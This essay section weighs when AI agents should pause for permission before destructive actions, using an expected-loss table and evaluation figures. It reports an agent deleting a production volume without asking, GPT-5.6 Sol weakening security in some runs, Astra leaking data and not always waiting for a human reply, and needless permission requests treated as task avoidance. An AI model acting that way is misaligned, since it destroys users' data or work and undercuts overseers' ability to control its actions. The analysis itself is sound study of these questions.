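This comparison assigns a loss of 1 to asking a question, as before, 3 to quitting, because somebody else has to finish the job, and 0.1 to detaching the volume. If it was the wrong volume, something stops working, and there is a 95% chance that somebody notices within the week and repairs the damage, at a loss of 5. Otherwise the data is gone. The table shows the expected loss for two probabilities of a wrong volume and two sizes of loss.

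| Response | 2% chance, loss of 20 | 65% chance, loss of 20 | 2% chance, loss of 1,000 | 65% chance, loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.4 | 13 | 20 | 650 |
| Detach, delete in a week | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Ask and wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Detaching is best when both the doubt and the stakes are low, and asking is best in the other three cases. If nobody is available to answer, the agent should detach the volume when the chance of a mistake is 2%, even at the higher stakes, but quit when the chance is 65%. Detaching is reversible, so it protects against an unlikely mistake, but it causes an outage if the volume is in use, which makes it a poor response when a mistake is probable.

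The table leaves out looking again because how much it helps depends on the check. The agent should nearly always look again first, because doing so takes little effort and can move the agent from one column to another. BlackSwan relies on read-only checks for the same reason. But repeating a check that can't tell the two cases apart doesn't help, and some checks do damage, as with the broken SQLite database.

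*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives similar advice. Waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, so it suggests that Claude find a way to pose its question, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. But it asks for special caution with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes spread further when an agent works on its own. Anthropic thinks the moment before such an action is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The written guidance has not been enough to ensure that agents pause. Three months after Anthropic published it, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production volume without asking anyone.

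### What needless questions cost

OpenAI treats unnecessary requests for permission as a form of misbehaviour, which it classes as task avoidance. Its safety document for GPT-5.6 includes a test called Confirmation Consent, which covers cases where an agent asks for permission although the task is clear enough to carry out and no policy or ambiguity requires it to. The test measures how well a second model can detect this behaviour by reading the agent's reasoning, so its score doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 asks needlessly.

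The definition also depends on facts that the grader may not have, such as whether the volume is empty. If it is, asking about it is task avoidance, but otherwise asking is good judgement. If a developer penalised questions using a grader that had not seen the listing, the agent could learn to stop asking about full volumes too.

There is a strong case for letting agents continue when something surprises them. People use agents largely so that they don't have to watch the work, and an agent that stops at midnight over a harmless log file wastes the rest of the night. Stopping can also do damage, since an agent that halts halfway through a migration may leave an application split between two databases. Users who tire of questions may turn the safeguards off. In *The Intervention Paradox*, interrupting agents that were mostly right made them perform worse.

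The case against stopping an agent is stronger for better models. In OpenAI's tests in office software, a policy on when to pause for approval cut the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol weakened security from 8.1% to 1.9%. GPT-6 Astra never weakened security, with or without the policy. The policy also didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3% of runs without it and 4.5% with it. These figures don't include any unnecessary pauses the policy caused.

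Most of an agent's writes are easy to reverse, and for those the evidence favours going ahead, even after a mild surprise, and mentioning the surprise in the final report. The case for autonomy is weakest for the small share of actions that nobody can undo. Before a destructive action, the agent should run a check that could prove it wrong and choose a reversible version if there is one. If the result contradicts its reason for acting, it should ask a person, include the evidence, and do other work while it waits. It should quit only if nobody answers and a mistake is likely. If the loss would be enormous, it should ask even when nothing looks odd, as the checking threshold from the storage example implies.

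An agent that asks must also wait for a real answer, which Astra did not always do in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises. For the few actions that matter most, the software that runs the agent can hold the command until a person replies.
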